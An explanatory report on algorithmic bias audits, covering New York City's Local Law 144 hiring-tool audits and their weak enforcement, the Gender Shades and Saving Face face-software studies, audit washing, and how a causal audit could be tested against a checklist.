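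Some employers had no data to give. One did not know its candidates' sex, so it assumed that half were women because about half the US population is. If it made the same assumption about the candidates the tool selected, the impact ratio would be 1.00 whichever candidates those were. Other clients believed that their tools could not be biased because they had never collected data on race or sex.

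The rules also include almost nothing on how to choose the data, one auditor said, so someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." The auditor denied ever doing this, and the interviews do not show how often it happens.

The interviewees did not agree on what an auditor is. Some only calculated the ratios, while others also advised clients on improving them or prepared clients for an audit by someone else. Two refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. Some employers had asked another of their own departments to do the audit and counted it as independent.

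The interviewees also saw benefits. One said the audits gave clients a single document describing their AI system, and another said employees outside the technical teams began to feel entitled to a say in how their company used AI. These gains are plausible, but many of the interviewees sell audits or related advice and would be expected to notice them.

Groves and colleagues present evidence that the law lets employers and auditors do very little. They conclude more broadly that it has failed to protect job applicants, but they did not measure what happened to any applicants. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the law while the city was writing the rules, so they were not neutral observers. Wright and colleagues rely on interviews from this study for their suspicion that employers hide bad audits, so the two studies are not independent evidence of it.

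### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits.

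The 17 potential violations may involve fewer than 17 companies, since one company can break several rules. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had published the results. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU, so all of them had published something. The comparison therefore shows that the department missed problems in the audits it read, but it doesn't show how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

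The department did not use its workbook for these reviews or seek the help available from the city's technology office. It waited for complaints instead of looking for violations, and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

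The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. The first point is weak, because a department that misses most complaints and most problems in the audits it reads would have little evidence either way. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. For example, it will train staff to handle complaints and will ask some employers to demonstrate their tools. But it refused to find out why complaints are so rare, to set up a way to look for violations when no one has complained, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller found.

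Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement was allowed but rarely used. If the Comptroller is right, the city could look for violations without changing the law.

DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under this law. Both firms would benefit if employers expected stricter enforcement, but their accounts of the Comptroller's findings agree. City & State (2026) reports that in 2025 the Comptroller also found weak oversight of AI in New York State's own agencies.

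### What companies did after a public audit

In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing whether a face belonged to a man or a woman. Their study, *Gender Shades*, used photographs of members of parliament and found far more errors for women with darker skin than for men with lighter skin. They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies two months later.

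*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original study had not named. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in the 2018 study | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
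| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and the software also became more accurate overall. IBM and Microsoft mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them. The researchers had not shared the test photographs, but their paper included enough information to rebuild the collection, so the companies may have tuned their software to this test.

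The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks in the table. Nobody had tested their software in 2017, so their gaps may have fallen just as quickly from a higher starting point. The companies named in the audit were not chosen at random, and may have been more able or willing to improve. Buolamwini was also evaluating the effects of her own audit. The study makes it likely that public criticism sped up the repairs, but we cannot tell from it by how much.

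A company's own figures may overstate how much it has improved. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for women with darker skin, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, which left out many of the hard cases.

### Improvement on the task that was audited

In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested whether the improvement extended to other tasks. In October 2019 they ran software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 for each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin. Microsoft and Amazon had been publicly criticised in earlier audits for errors in guessing sex, while Clarifai had not been audited.

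| Company | Gap in guessing sex | Gap in guessing age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.50 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Microsoft's gap in guessing sex was one photograph in 400. Amazon's gap had been 31.4 points a year earlier and seems to have narrowed greatly after Raji and Buolamwini named the company, although the two tests used different photographs and the companies may have trained their software on some of the same celebrities. But both companies' software was far less accurate at guessing the ages of women with darker skin. Clarifai's gap in guessing age was smaller, but this does not indicate good performance, since its software was correct only 55% of the time.

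This may be because companies repair only what an audit has exposed. But nobody had measured the gap in age estimation before the first audit, so it could have been even larger in 2017. Either way, improvement on a repeat of the same test does not prove a general repair. NIST found a similar problem in 2019 when it tested 189 algorithms on whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

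### Which audits led to change

The face software is an unusually well-documented success. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, and examples from journalism, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some audits led to any change, and that journalists' investigations had the most impact. Reporting by The Markup, for example, helped end the use of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities. Legal pressure from the British campaign group Foxglove helped end the use of the algorithm that set pupils' A-level grades.

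The review can't be used to calculate a success rate for audits. Outside academia, Birhane and colleagues chose prominent organisations, whose work is more likely to have had an effect. They also counted press coverage as an impact, and academic studies may take years to change anything. Their most useful conclusion for auditors is that specific audits work better. An audit that names the product, the fault and the repair needed is harder to ignore than a general warning about bias.

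What happens after an audit often matters more than when it is done or whether the auditors are internal or external. Internal auditors may fail to persuade their managers, and outside auditors are easier to dismiss. Academic researchers tend to stop once they have published their measurements, whereas campaign groups go on to sue, lobby or organise the people affected.

### Can an audit make a harmful system look safe?

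Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that improve a company's reputation without making its product safer. Birhane and colleagues give the example of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA and set the scope of the audit. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and said the audit was too general to support any specific demand for fixes. HireVue stopped analysing candidates' faces only after a privacy group filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

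Employers could also use some of the New York audits to mislead worried candidates without saying anything false. Gerchick and colleagues found one report, based entirely on test data, that marked every result green. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most candidates was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit by this firm in which a tool had failed anything.

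A more fundamental criticism is that an accurate audit can make a harmful task seem acceptable. Raji, Gebru and colleagues point out that software for guessing sex from a face can harm people even when it works as designed, because it has no category for people who are neither men nor women and can reinforce stereotypes about everyone else. Closing the gap in error rates does not prevent these harms and could make the software easier to sell.

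Audits also tend to focus on harms that are easy to count. Local Law 144 requires figures for race and sex but not for disability or age, and auditors may leave out very small groups. In the reports Wright and colleagues studied, auditors excluded 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous people. An auditor who measures only accuracy may encourage a fix that causes a different harm. IBM, for example, tried to make its face software work better for more people by building a collection of Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

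Defenders of audits reply that most of these faults come from badly designed rules. Wright and colleagues would apply the New York law to any tool that scores or ranks candidates, however the employer claims to use it. A missing report would then be much better evidence of a violation. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio and, like Gerchick and colleagues, want a central public collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to keep old audits available. Groves and colleagues want software vendors to share responsibility with employers, which would make it easier for auditors to get data.

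These changes would fix most of the problems in New York, although some would work only alongside others. A minimum ratio on its own would give employers with bad results another reason to hide them, so the city would also have to check who is using these tools. Better rules would do less to address the criticism that some tasks should not be automated at all. An auditor can raise that question only if the client or the law allows an audit to conclude that the system should be shut down.

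### What these studies leave untested

None of the New York studies measured whether the law reduced discrimination. Researchers would need to know how candidates fared before and after employers began auditing their tools, and the published reports do not include this information. The effect of an employer's decision to stop using a tool is also hard to judge, because the human recruiters who replace it may be more or less biased, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

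These studies also do not compare causal risk analysis with a simpler checklist. The New York audits resemble a checklist, since the auditor calculates ratios and does not have to explain them. Their poor results are not evidence that causal analysis would do better, because many of the problems came from missing data, weak enforcement and employers' freedom to exempt themselves. An employer could also leave a careful causal analysis unpublished.

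The evidence from face software is mixed on whether an audit needs to identify the cause of a problem. *Gender Shades* measured an accuracy gap without proving its cause, and the companies still reduced it, presumably because their own engineers could investigate. This suggests that a simple measurement can be enough when the company has the skill and a strong reason to act. But an auditor who suspected that the training data contained too few darker-skinned women would have had a reason to test other tasks, and might have found the gap in age estimation much sooner.

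*Saving Face* also cites research on tax audits in Australia and Malaysia, where companies paid more of their tax after auditors examined how they prepared their accounts as well as the accounts themselves. This gives some support to the idea that auditors should look beyond a system's outputs, but reviewing a company's procedures differs from causal analysis, and a tax authority has powers that most AI auditors lack.

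A direct test would randomly assign similar systems to a causal audit or a checklist, then count the harms over the following year. Economists have already run an experiment on pollution auditors in India, so this kind of research is possible. If 10% of systems caused serious harm after a checklist and 5% after a causal audit, researchers would need about 430 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer systems if they counted wrong decisions within each one, provided that the systems did similar work, such as screening job applications.

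Both groups of auditors would need the same number of hours, because otherwise the causal audits might do better only by taking longer. The researchers would also have to look for harm in the same way in both groups. If they relied on the failures listed in the audit reports, the more thorough method could appear to make systems worse because it would list more failures.
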